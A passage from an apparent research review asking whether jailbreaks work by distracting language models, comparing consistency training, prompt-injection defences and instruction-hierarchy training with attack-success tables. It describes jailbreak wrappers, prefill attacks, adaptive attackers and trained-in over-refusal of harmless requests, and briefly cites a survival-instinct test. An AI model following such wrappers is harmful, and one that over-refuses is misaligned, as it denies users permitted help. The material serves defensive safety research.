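Gautam and colleagues applied the same idea to other parts of the network. Their attention consistency training compares how each head distributes its attention in the wrapped and clean prompts, at the tokens the two prompts share. If $P$ and $Q$ are the two distributions and $M$ is their average, the penalty for one head at one token is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

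$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j P_j \ln\frac{P_j}{M_j} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j Q_j \ln\frac{Q_j}{M_j}$$

The penalty is zero when the two attention distributions are identical and at most $\ln 2$, about 0.69. If a head splits its attention 80:20 between two tokens in the clean prompt and 20:80 in the wrapped one, the penalty is about 0.19. The other new method, MLP consistency training, compares the directions of the activations inside the MLPs.

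Attention matching is especially relevant to the distraction account. If wrappers work by drawing attention away from the request, training the model to attend to the wrapped prompt as it does to the clean one should restore refusals. The table gives the attack success rate (%) on ClearHarm before and after each kind of training.

| Model | Before | BCT | MLP matching | Attention matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
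| Gemma 3 4B | 51 | 61 | 52 | 23 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49 | 51 | 50 | 24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35 | 27 | 36 | 31 |
| Qwen3 4B | 6 | 8 | 11 | 27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 34 | 36 | 30 |

Attention matching halved attack success in the two Gemma models, changed it little in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and more than quadrupled it in Qwen3 4B, which had refused almost everything before. All five models ended up between 23% and 31%. This suggests that the training also altered refusal in some more general way, because restoring each model's own behaviour on clean prompts would probably not have brought the rates so close together. Each figure comes from 100 prompts, so the smaller differences may be chance.

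On a held-out sycophancy test, the same method removed about 98% of the effect of a user's wrong suggestion, averaged over the five models. A suggested answer may therefore work largely by redirecting the model's attention, while most of these jailbreaks need a further explanation. On another sycophancy test, however, the average rate of agreement with the user fell only from 90% to 84%.

BCT's failure in this table is hard to reconcile with Irpan and colleagues' results, since the two studies share two models. In Gemma 3 27B, BCT cut attack success on ClearHarm from 76.4% to 11.0% in Irpan and colleagues' study but left it at about 50% in Gautam and colleagues' study. Gautam and colleagues had far fewer training examples, with only 164 suitable requests for that model, and trained a small set of added parameters. Their results therefore don't show that matching attention is generally better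 than matching replies.

### Whether the training carries over to other failures

Gautam and colleagues also tested whether training against one failure reduces others, as the trait claim predicts. They used Gemma 3 27B.

BCT on jailbreaks cut the effect of a user's wrong suggestion to 42% of its original size, even though the training included no examples of sycophancy. But the same training didn't reduce jailbreaks, whose success rate went from 49% to 51%. The drop in sycophancy therefore didn't come from the model learning to resist jailbreaks, so it isn't good evidence of a shared weakness.

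Training in the other direction gave a clearer negative result. MLP matching on sycophancy removed 96% of the effect of wrong suggestions but only reduced attack success from 49% to 47%. It did weaken prefill attacks, reducing the compliance they added from 52 to 34 percentage points.

The results seem to show some transfer, but not the kind that would best support the trait claim. Gautam, Shah and colleagues also write in a summary of the paper that they cherry-picked the strongest methods for these tests. The comparison has no control for ordinary fine-tuning, which can matter a good deal. In a related experiment on the same model, training on general instructions alone raised refusal on ClearHarm from 49% to 65%.

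Another transfer result from Gautam and colleagues is unusable as it stands because the paper contradicts itself. They trained the model to stay calm when a user repeatedly rejects its answers. In the main text, they report that jailbreak success then rose from 0.49 to 0.87, but in an appendix they give 0.87 as the refusal rate, which would mean that the training made the model much safer.

Prefill attacks show the limits of matching internal states. The attacker's words come after the prompt, so the matching loss has nothing to correct. Attention matching left the extra compliance caused by the attack almost unchanged. BCT, which trains the output at the point where the attacker's words take effect, reduced it to zero in both models tested. Gautam and colleagues conclude that consistency training works only when what it matches suits the structure of the failure.

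BCT also changes the network's activations differently from the three internal methods. In Gemma 3 4B trained against sycophancy, the internal methods shifted activations in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.75 at one middle layer. BCT's shift was unrelated to theirs at that layer and pointed partly the opposite way in deeper layers.

### Ignoring instructions hidden in data

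Prompt injections are instructions hidden in the data a model processes. They suit consistency training better than role-play does, because the model should ignore them completely.

*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) tested ACT and BCT against injections in five open reasoning models. Training used 500 pairs of prompts, one with an injection and one without, plus 500 harmless prompts to preserve ordinary behaviour. In Qwen3-8B, the success rate of injections on a benchmark not used in training fell from 73.9% to 2.7% with ACT and 4.0% with BCT. Accuracy on a separate set of tasks without injections fell only slightly, from 81.2% to 80.4% with ACT and 78.2% with BCT.

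Both defences were weaker against an attacker model trained to break the defended system. With eight attempts per task, the attacker succeeded at least once on 59.3% of tasks against Qwen3-8B with ACT and 94.4% with BCT. Against Gemma-4-E4B, it succeeded more than 95% of the time with either defence.

Shah and colleagues trained separate versions of the same models against jailbreaks, using about 100 pairs each. The table shows, in percentages, how often a similarly trained attacker then obtained harmful content and how accurate the models were on MMLU.

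| Model | Attack success, untrained | With ACT | With BCT | MMLU, untrained | With ACT | With BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94 | 1 | 1 | 83.1 | 75.2 | 80.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 0 | 30 | 80.3 | 75.0 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 14 | 36 | 60.9 | 57.4 | 58.8 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88 | 33 | 57 | 69.6 | 66.9 | 69.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97 | 0 | 15 | 75.9 | 70.1 | 73.5 |

Here ACT did better than BCT in four models and equally well in the fifth, whereas BCT did better on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The loss in this version of ACT covered only about six tokens, those that end the user's turn and open the assistant's. The short suffix that Irpan and colleagues used therefore can't by itself explain why their version of ACT was weak.

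One likely reason for the reversal is that BCT has to teach a reasoning model to imitate a whole chain of reasoning, while ACT takes effect before the reasoning starts. To test this, Shah and colleagues replaced the defended models' reasoning with the undefended model's reasoning in favour of complying. The ACT models still refused at least 98% of the time, whereas most of the BCT models often complied. ACT's stronger training may also have contributed. They trained ACT for up to 70 passes through the data, and it lowered MMLU scores by 2.7 to 7.9 points. The drop was larger than BCT's in every model.

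These results have limited relevance to distraction because the jailbreaks in this study reworded the request instead of surrounding it with other text. The model had to recognise the same harmful aim in different words, and there was no separate wrapper to ignore.

ACT also seems to have worked more by making the models inclined to refuse than by teaching them to ignore irrelevant context. Shah and colleagues averaged the change that ACT had made to the activations at the start of the assistant's turn, which gave one direction per layer. Adding these directions to Qwen3-8B without ACT training made it refuse every jailbreak, and subtracting them from the ACT-trained model cut its refusals to about 1%. At that strength, the model without ACT training also refused 21% of harmless prompts. At half the strength, it refused 61% of jailbreaks and no harmless prompts, so the effect of adding the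 directions depends partly on what the request contains. Adding and subtracting the directions had the same effects on Qwen3-1.7B, with more false refusals, but only partial effects on the other three models.

Shah and colleagues have models trained to ignore injections and models trained to resist jailbreaks, but they don't report testing either group on the other's attacks. Doing so would be more informative and take little extra work. If training against injections alone made the models harder to jailbreak, that would be evidence of a shared ability to ignore irrelevant context. Training on harmless distractors, which contain no instructions, would be a stricter test.

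### Matching how well the model does

BCT and ACT both train a model to respond the same with and without the wrapper. This is too strict when the model should respond to part of the wrapper, as it usually should to a persona. In *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) require only that the model do equally well in each version of a task.

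Their method, anchor invariance regularisation, groups different prompts that express the same underlying aim. Some of these prompts are anchors, such as multiple-choice questions, which a simple program can mark reliably. The others are open-ended and include common jailbreak wrappers. Another language model judges those replies, less reliably. If $u_c$ is the model's average score on version $c$, the added penalty is

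$$\sum_{c \,\neq\, \text{anchor}} \bigl(u_c - \bar{u}_{\text{anchor}}\bigr)^2$$

where training treats the anchor's score $\bar{u}_{\text{anchor}}$ as a constant. This detail matters a great deal. Suppose a model scores 0.9 on the anchor and 0.5 on the jailbreak version. An ordinary penalty on the gap would be satisfied if both scores fell to 0.5. With the anchor held constant, the penalty can only close the gap by changing the open-ended score.

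Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B with reinforcement learning on a mixture of safety, moral reasoning and mathematics. They counted a group of prompt versions as correct only if the model handled every version correctly. GPT-5.2 handled 84% of individual safety prompts correctly but only 18% of the groups.

On safety prompts built by a different procedure from the training data, the share of groups correct was 13.7% with ordinary reinforcement learning, 8.8% with the two-sided penalty, and 60.8% with the anchored penalty. Averaged over all three subjects, the anchored penalty added 12.71 percentage points on prompts like those in training and 33.49 on those built differently.

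The anchor also helped when the judge was very poor. In one test, Wang and colleagues rewarded open-ended replies simply for containing stock refusal phrases. With ordinary training, the model learned to produce the phrases without becoming safer, but it became safer with the anchored penalty.

These gains show that a model can be trained to respond consistently across versions of a task. They don't show whether consistency in mathematics improved safety, because the model was trained directly on jailbreak wrappers and on all three subjects at once. The main results also include no measure of over-refusal.

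### Filtering, detecting or ignoring too much

A model could pass all of these jailbreak tests without learning to filter out irrelevant context. It might instead learn to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, become more cautious in general, or stop following even harmless wrappers. Researchers can distinguish these outcomes by also testing the model on harmless requests.

| What the model has learned | Harmful request in a wrapper | Harmless request in a wrapper | Harmless request on its own |
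|---|---|---|---|
| To filter the wrapper when judging harm | Refuses | Answers, in character | Answers |
| To detect jailbreaks | Refuses | Refuses | Answers |
| To be more cautious | Refuses | Refuses more often | Refuses more often |
| To ignore wrappers altogether | Refuses | Answers, out of character | Answers |

Every jailbreak pair in Irpan and colleagues' training data had a refusal as its target, so a model could fit the data perfectly by refusing any prompt that looked like a jailbreak, without learning to filter out the wrapper.

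The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash suggest that BCT taught something like this. After BCT, the model answered fewer harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, with the share falling by 25 percentage points. On XSTest, whose plain questions merely sound alarming, the share fell from 89.5% to 77.9%. That drop could be chance because the test had only 86 questions, but it may mean that the model also became more cautious in general. In Gemma 3 27B, BCT lowered the share by 7.7 points on the jailbreak-style requests and left it unchanged on XSTest.

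ACT came closer to filtering but gave less protection against jailbreaks. In the two Gemma 3 models, it reduced jailbreaks somewhat, and the share of harmless jailbreak-style requests that the models answered rose to 100%. Irpan and colleagues speculate that ACT makes a model good at avoiding false alarms but prone to missing real jailbreaks.

BCT does not have to cause over-refusal. Irpan and colleagues chose the final models by a score that balanced safety against helpfulness, and some other BCT settings for Gemini 2.5 Flash produced fewer false refusals but somewhat less safety. They also left out the harmless examples that developers normally add to safety training, and they expect that including them would solve much of the problem.

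It is harder to judge whether the models ignore too much, because the tests of harmless requests measured only whether a model refused. A model that answered the question but ignored an instruction to play a sea captain would have passed. Irpan and colleagues raise this concern and note that their tests were not exhaustive.

Gautam and colleagues' persona experiment suggests that the worry is justified. They gave a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model biographical facts about a famous person without asking it to play that person. Before BCT, the model given 32 facts took on the identity of harmful figures 93% of the time and benign figures 97% of the time. BCT on facts about Hitler alone reduced both rates to zero, as did BCT on facts about Gandhi. The model had learned not to adopt any identity from such facts, whether harmful or benign. That may be the right response when nobody has asked for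 a role, but the researchers did not report whether the trained model would still play Marie Curie on request.

Wang and colleagues found a similar limit. A moderate penalty improved both accuracy and consistency, but a very strong one lowered accuracy. They attribute the drop to the model losing cues that legitimately distinguish one version from another.

Harmless requests in the same wrappers would improve the training data if they had the right targets. If the target were the reply to the clean prompt, as in ordinary BCT, the model would learn to drop the persona. The target should instead be the model's existing reply to the wrapped request, including the captain's voice, while harmful requests keep the refusals to their clean prompts as targets. The model could then no longer fit the data just by detecting the wrapper, because the same persona would be paired with answers in some examples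 and refusals in others.

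## Whether training against distraction protects against harmful requests

If distractibility is a general trait, a model that learns to ignore irrelevant text in harmless tasks should also become harder to jailbreak. To test this directly, researchers could train a model on harmless tasks with irrelevant text added, keeping harmful requests, jailbreak wrappers and refusals out of the training data, and then measure how often it refuses harmful requests placed in jailbreak wrappers.

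Training on jailbreaks can't show whether training against distraction protects against harmful requests, because the model may just learn to detect jailbreaks. This limitation applies to Irpan and colleagues' consistency training and to *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026), whose jailbreak training data are 100 wrapped requests from HarmBench.

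### Rewarding a model for finding the useful text

The best-documented training against distraction comes from Lee and colleagues, who also built NoisyBench. In their training set, NoisyInstruct, questions appear alone, with a distractor, with a hint, or with both. The distractors are the same kinds as those in NoisyBench but come from different sources. A hint is background information that helps with the question without giving the answer.

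Lee and colleagues used this set for supervised fine-tuning and for reinforcement learning. In their reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question, and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. They added a rationale-aware reward for copying or paraphrasing the useful information into a marked part of the reasoning, and a judge model checks whether the two match.

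Suppose a model writes one wrong answer, one right answer that uses the hint, and one right answer that doesn't. Under the outcome reward they score 0, 1 and 1, so training strengthens both right answers equally. With an extra point for using the hint, they score 0, 2 and 1. The average is now 1, so training strengthens only the answer that used the hint.

The table gives average scores on NoisyBench for three small models.

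| Model | Distractor | Untrained | Prompting | Supervised fine-tuning | Outcome reward | Outcome and rationale-aware rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Documents | 35.7 | 34.8 | 21.2 | 38.1 | 44.6 (printed as 55.5) |
| Qwen3-4B | Chats | 34.8 | 32.6 | 21.7 | 39.2 | 40.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Hard negatives | 24.6 | 25.0 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Documents | 11.6 | 12.0 | 8.9 | 19.5 | 23.9 |
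| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Chats | 23.0 | 16.7 | 17.4 | 21.6 | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Hard negatives | 6.3 | 14.4 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Documents | 45.5 | 45.6 | 32.1 | 46.2 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Chats | 49.4 | 48.6 | 34.6 | 50.3 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Hard negatives | 41.6 | 42.2 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

The rationale-aware reward gave the best average in every row, but its largest reported gain is incorrect. Lee and colleagues report that the average for Qwen3-4B with random documents rose from 35.7 to 55.5, yet the harmonic mean of the 11 underlying scores is only 44.6. Most of the remaining lead over the outcome reward comes from one logic test, where the score rose from 15.9 to 33.4. In the other eight rows, the rationale-aware reward beat the outcome reward by 0.2 to 4.9 points.

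The Qwen models' starting scores are also puzzling. Untrained Qwen3-4B averaged 45.2 with random documents in the main benchmark, higher than any of its scores in the first row here. The DeepSeek distillation has the same starting scores in both places, so its gains are easier to interpret. With an ordinary mean instead of a harmonic one, its average with random documents rises from 36.2 to 45.2, a gain of 25% rather than the reported 106%.

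Supervised fine-tuning lowered the average in eight of the nine rows. Lee and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as it learns new ones. Supervised fine-tuning worked much better in *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025). Training Qwen3-8B on about 5,100 carefully filtered examples raised its accuracy on a general-knowledge test with distractors from about 4% to 56%. The distractors were second tasks, such as logic puzzles, with instructions to carry them out, so the model learned to reject competing instructions, which is different from ignoring text that contains no instructions.

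### The missing transfer test

Neither study shows whether training against distraction protects models from jailbreaks. Lee and colleagues tested jailbreaks with random text added, but only on models without this training. NoisyInstruct also includes safety data, some of it from a benchmark of jailbreak attacks, so if the trained models resisted jailbreaks, that data could be the reason. Zhang and colleagues' main tests cover knowledge, mathematics, instruction following, tool use and judging other models' answers, but not harmful requests.

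Some of Lee and colleagues' alignment scores improved. With random documents as distractors, the distilled DeepSeek model's score on a test for signs of a survival instinct rose from 56.2 to 85.6 after training with both rewards. But prompting alone raised it to 79.5, and the test doesn't measure refusal. Training with the rationale-aware reward also improved scores on questions without distractors, so some of the gains probably reflect better general ability.

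No published study appears to have directly tested whether training a model to ignore distractions helps it resist jailbreaks, or the reverse. The reverse test would train a model to resist jailbreaks and then measure how much irrelevant sentences lower its accuracy on ordinary problems. Zhang and colleagues examined whether a later stage of training changes distractibility, but that stage was reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, not safety training. They conclude that it made OLMo-2-7B more distractible, but the column labels in their results table imply the opposite.

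Even if training against distraction carried over to harmful requests, it might not make models safer. A model that is better at picking out a harmful request from the text around it might recognise the harm more reliably, or it might carry out the request more competently. The most effective attack in Zhu and colleagues' study seemed to work because the main model ignored the added text.

### Training models to follow an instruction hierarchy

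The closest evidence comes from training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, a rule about which instructions take priority when they conflict. The developer's system prompt usually outranks the user's message, which outranks text from tools, such as a web page.

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this training in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). For many of the conflicts between instructions, they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to reply as if it had never seen the lower-priority instruction. They call this context ignorance, and it closely resembles training against distraction. They left jailbreaks out of the data to see whether the training would carry over to them. Robustness to jailbreaks rose by more than 30% compared with a model that had only the general training data.

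However, the training data included some jailbreak-like material. For example, when a user told the model to become an unrestricted persona, the target was a refusal. The test also put the jailbreaks in the system message, which has the highest priority, so the hierarchy gave the model no reason to reject them. The model may have become more likely to refuse anything that looked like an attack. It did answer fewer harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers than the comparison model did.

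Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) ran a better-controlled test in *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*. They used reinforcement learning on 7,192 prompts about matters such as formatting, with no safety examples. In half of the prompts, the system message conflicted with the user's request. In one, for example, the system message requires at least eight highlighted sections, while the user asks for no special formatting. They trained a control version on the same number of prompts without conflicts.

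They then added general safety rules to the system prompt and tested the models on jailbreaks from WildJailbreak. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each model fulfilled, and then the percentage of benign prompts it answered after training with conflicts.

| Model | Harmful, untrained | Harmful, trained without conflicts | Harmful, trained with conflicts | Benign, trained with conflicts |
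|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 73.3 | 61.5 | 54.7 | 98.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.1 | 58.0 | 41.3 | 97.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 49.6 | 41.1 | 31.8 | 96.4 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 88.1 | 94.5 | 71.1 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 38.2 | – | 24.0 | 96.4 |

In the four models with a control, training on conflicts left harmful compliance 7 to 23 percentage points lower than in the control. Training on conflicts over formatting can therefore help a model resist jailbreaks, though the protection is far from complete. The control matters because ordinary instruction training accounts for more than half of the improvement in Qwen3-4B.

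How a model responds to benign prompts matters just as much as how it responds to harmful ones. When Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B without letting it reason before answering, it fulfilled only 0.15% of the harmful requests, but it had mostly stopped answering altogether and answered only 12.8% of the benign prompts.

More recently, OpenAI applied the idea to a larger model. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini on simple rules that a program can check, such as keeping a PIN secret or avoiding a banned word. During training, another model searched for messages that would make GPT-5-Mini break the rules. The team excluded jailbreaks from the tasks because a program can't grade them objectively.

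When the system prompt included a safety policy, training reduced unsafe behaviour on a separate set of difficult conversations from 6.6% to 0.7%. People who refined their attacks as they tried to make the model break its rules succeeded on 11.7% of tasks after training, down from 36.2%. Those tasks were the same types as those used in training, so this second result shows resistance to new attacks, not transfer to harmful requests.

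In one family of training tasks, the attacker rewrote harmless requests to look forbidden, and the model lost reward for refusing them. When Guo and colleagues left these tasks out of training, the average safety score rose from 95.7% to 97.4%, but helpfulness on the same evaluations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

### Authority and relevance

Following an instruction hierarchy requires more than ignoring irrelevant text. A user's request for plain formatting is relevant to the reply, and the model should reject it only because the system prompt outranks it. Four pages about growing tomatoes contain no instructions, so the model has nothing to rank. A role-play jailbreak also depends on authority, because the user has the authority to choose a sea captain's voice but not to suspend the safety rules. Hierarchy training is therefore more relevant to role-play jailbreaks than to padding.

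Competing objectives therefore explain the successful transfer at least as well as distraction does. The models were trained to choose between conflicting instructions, and a jailbreak presents another conflict. The two recent studies also put the safety rules in the system prompt during the test. Better obedience to a written rule may not strengthen the refusals a model learned in safety training.

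Guo and colleagues' training also leaves one part of the distraction hypothesis untested, which is whether learning to ignore neutral text helps a model ignore a persuasive wrapper. Their attacker could use any argument or disguise it found, so the model probably practised on wrappers much like those in real jailbreaks. The training still had to carry over from harmless goals to harmful ones.

Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, offer a way to separate the two skills. They put 0, 4 or 8 harmless exchanges between a system instruction and a conflicting user message, then used the model's written reasoning to find where each failure began. The model might overlook the system instruction, notice it but misjudge which instruction takes priority, or judge correctly and still disobey it in the reply.

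On formatting rules, more intervening text caused more failures, and in Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B a growing share of those failures came from overlooking the instruction. That is what we would expect from distraction. The pattern differed in the safety conflicts, which involved attempts to extract protected text or gain access. Gemma rarely failed, Qwen mostly misjudged which instruction should take priority, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly reached the right decision but didn't carry it out.

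Overlooking the rule was therefore not the main problem in the safety conflicts, although a model's written reasoning is an imperfect record of what it does internally. These conflicts also involved secrets and access rather than requests for dangerous help. Applying the same method to wrapped harmful requests would show whether the models overlook the harm or notice it but fail to act on it.

In another test, Kariyappa and Suh told Gemma in the system prompt to answer only in English, then had the user ask for French. The share of replies that obeyed the system prompt fell from 61.7% after one intervening exchange to zero after eight. When they asked the model directly whether the instructions conflicted, it almost always answered correctly. It still had access to the rule but had stopped applying it, much as models given a harmful request within a role-play can recognise the harm without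 refusing.

### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would start with one chat model that refuses most plain harmful requests but is vulnerable to several kinds of wrapper. Researchers would train copies of it in three ways:

- The distractor-trained copies answer harmless questions surrounded by neutral text. The text contains no instructions, and the data contain no personas, safety examples or refusals.
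- The jailbreak-trained copies refuse harmful requests in padding and role-play wrappers, and answer harmless requests in the same wrappers, staying in character where appropriate. Nesting is left for the test.
- The control copies answer the same questions as the distractor-trained copies, with equally long additions that are useful. They practise on long prompts but have nothing to ignore.

All three groups need the same amount of training and the same method. The control group is essential because ordinary training can change refusal on its own. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) found attack success rates of 60% to 95% in models trained to reason on harmless material, compared with under 5% before that training. If distraction training used long reasoning, a similar side effect could hide a real benefit.

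Each group should include several training runs, since Chang and colleagues found that chance events in training account for much of the variation in jailbreak susceptibility. This is practical with small models; each of Zheng and colleagues' runs took 12 to 18 hours on four GPUs.

The researchers would first check that the distractor-trained copies ignore new kinds of irrelevant text in ordinary problems better than the control does. They would then test plain harmful requests and the same requests with padding, role-play and nesting, reporting each family separately. For a wrapper $w$, let $J_g(w)$ be the jailbreak effect in training group $g$. If $D$ is the distractor-trained group, $B$ the jailbreak-trained group and $C$ the control, the transfer ratio is

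$$T(w) = \frac{J_C(w) - J_D(w)}{J_C(w) - J_B(w)}$$

This ratio compares the protection from distraction training with that from jailbreak training. Suppose role-play lowers the refusal rate by 55 points in the control group, 35 in the distractor-trained group and 5 in the jailbreak-trained group. The ratio is then 20/50, so distraction training provides 40% as much protection as jailbreak training. The ratio is useful only when jailbreak training clearly works, because a denominator near zero would make it unstable.

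The test also needs about 390 independent requests per group to detect a rise in the refusal rate from 40% to 50% with 80% power. With 100 requests per group, it would reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more.

Testing harmless versions of the requests in the same wrappers would show whether a group has simply become more cautious. Judges should check that the replies are useful and follow the requested persona, since a model that stops speaking as a sea captain when asked to do so has learned to ignore too much. They should also score how harmful the answers are, so that confusion isn't mistaken for safety.

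The table gives each explanation's predictions, compared with the control.

| Explanation | Distractor-trained, padding | Distractor-trained, role-play and nesting | Jailbreak-trained, nesting | Jailbreak-trained, arithmetic with irrelevant sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared distraction | Refuses more | Refuses more | Refuses more | More accurate |
| Competing objectives | Little change | Little change | Refuses more if the training taught it to put safety above instructions | Little change |
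| Mismatched generalisation | Little change, because the training adds no safety examples | Little change | Refuses more only if nesting resembles the training wrappers | Little change |
| Shallow safety training | Little change | Little change | Refuses more at the start, but still continues a harmful reply once it has begun | Little change |

If the distractor-trained copies improved only under padding, that would support a shared mechanism for padding but not for the other wrappers. If they ignored irrelevant text well in ordinary problems but didn't improve under any wrapper, that would be strong evidence against the trait claim.

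Researchers could also train another group of copies on conflicting formatting instructions, as Zheng and colleagues did with their models. If that group resisted role-play jailbreaks much better than the distractor-trained copies, it would suggest that learning which instructions to obey matters more than learning which text to ignore.
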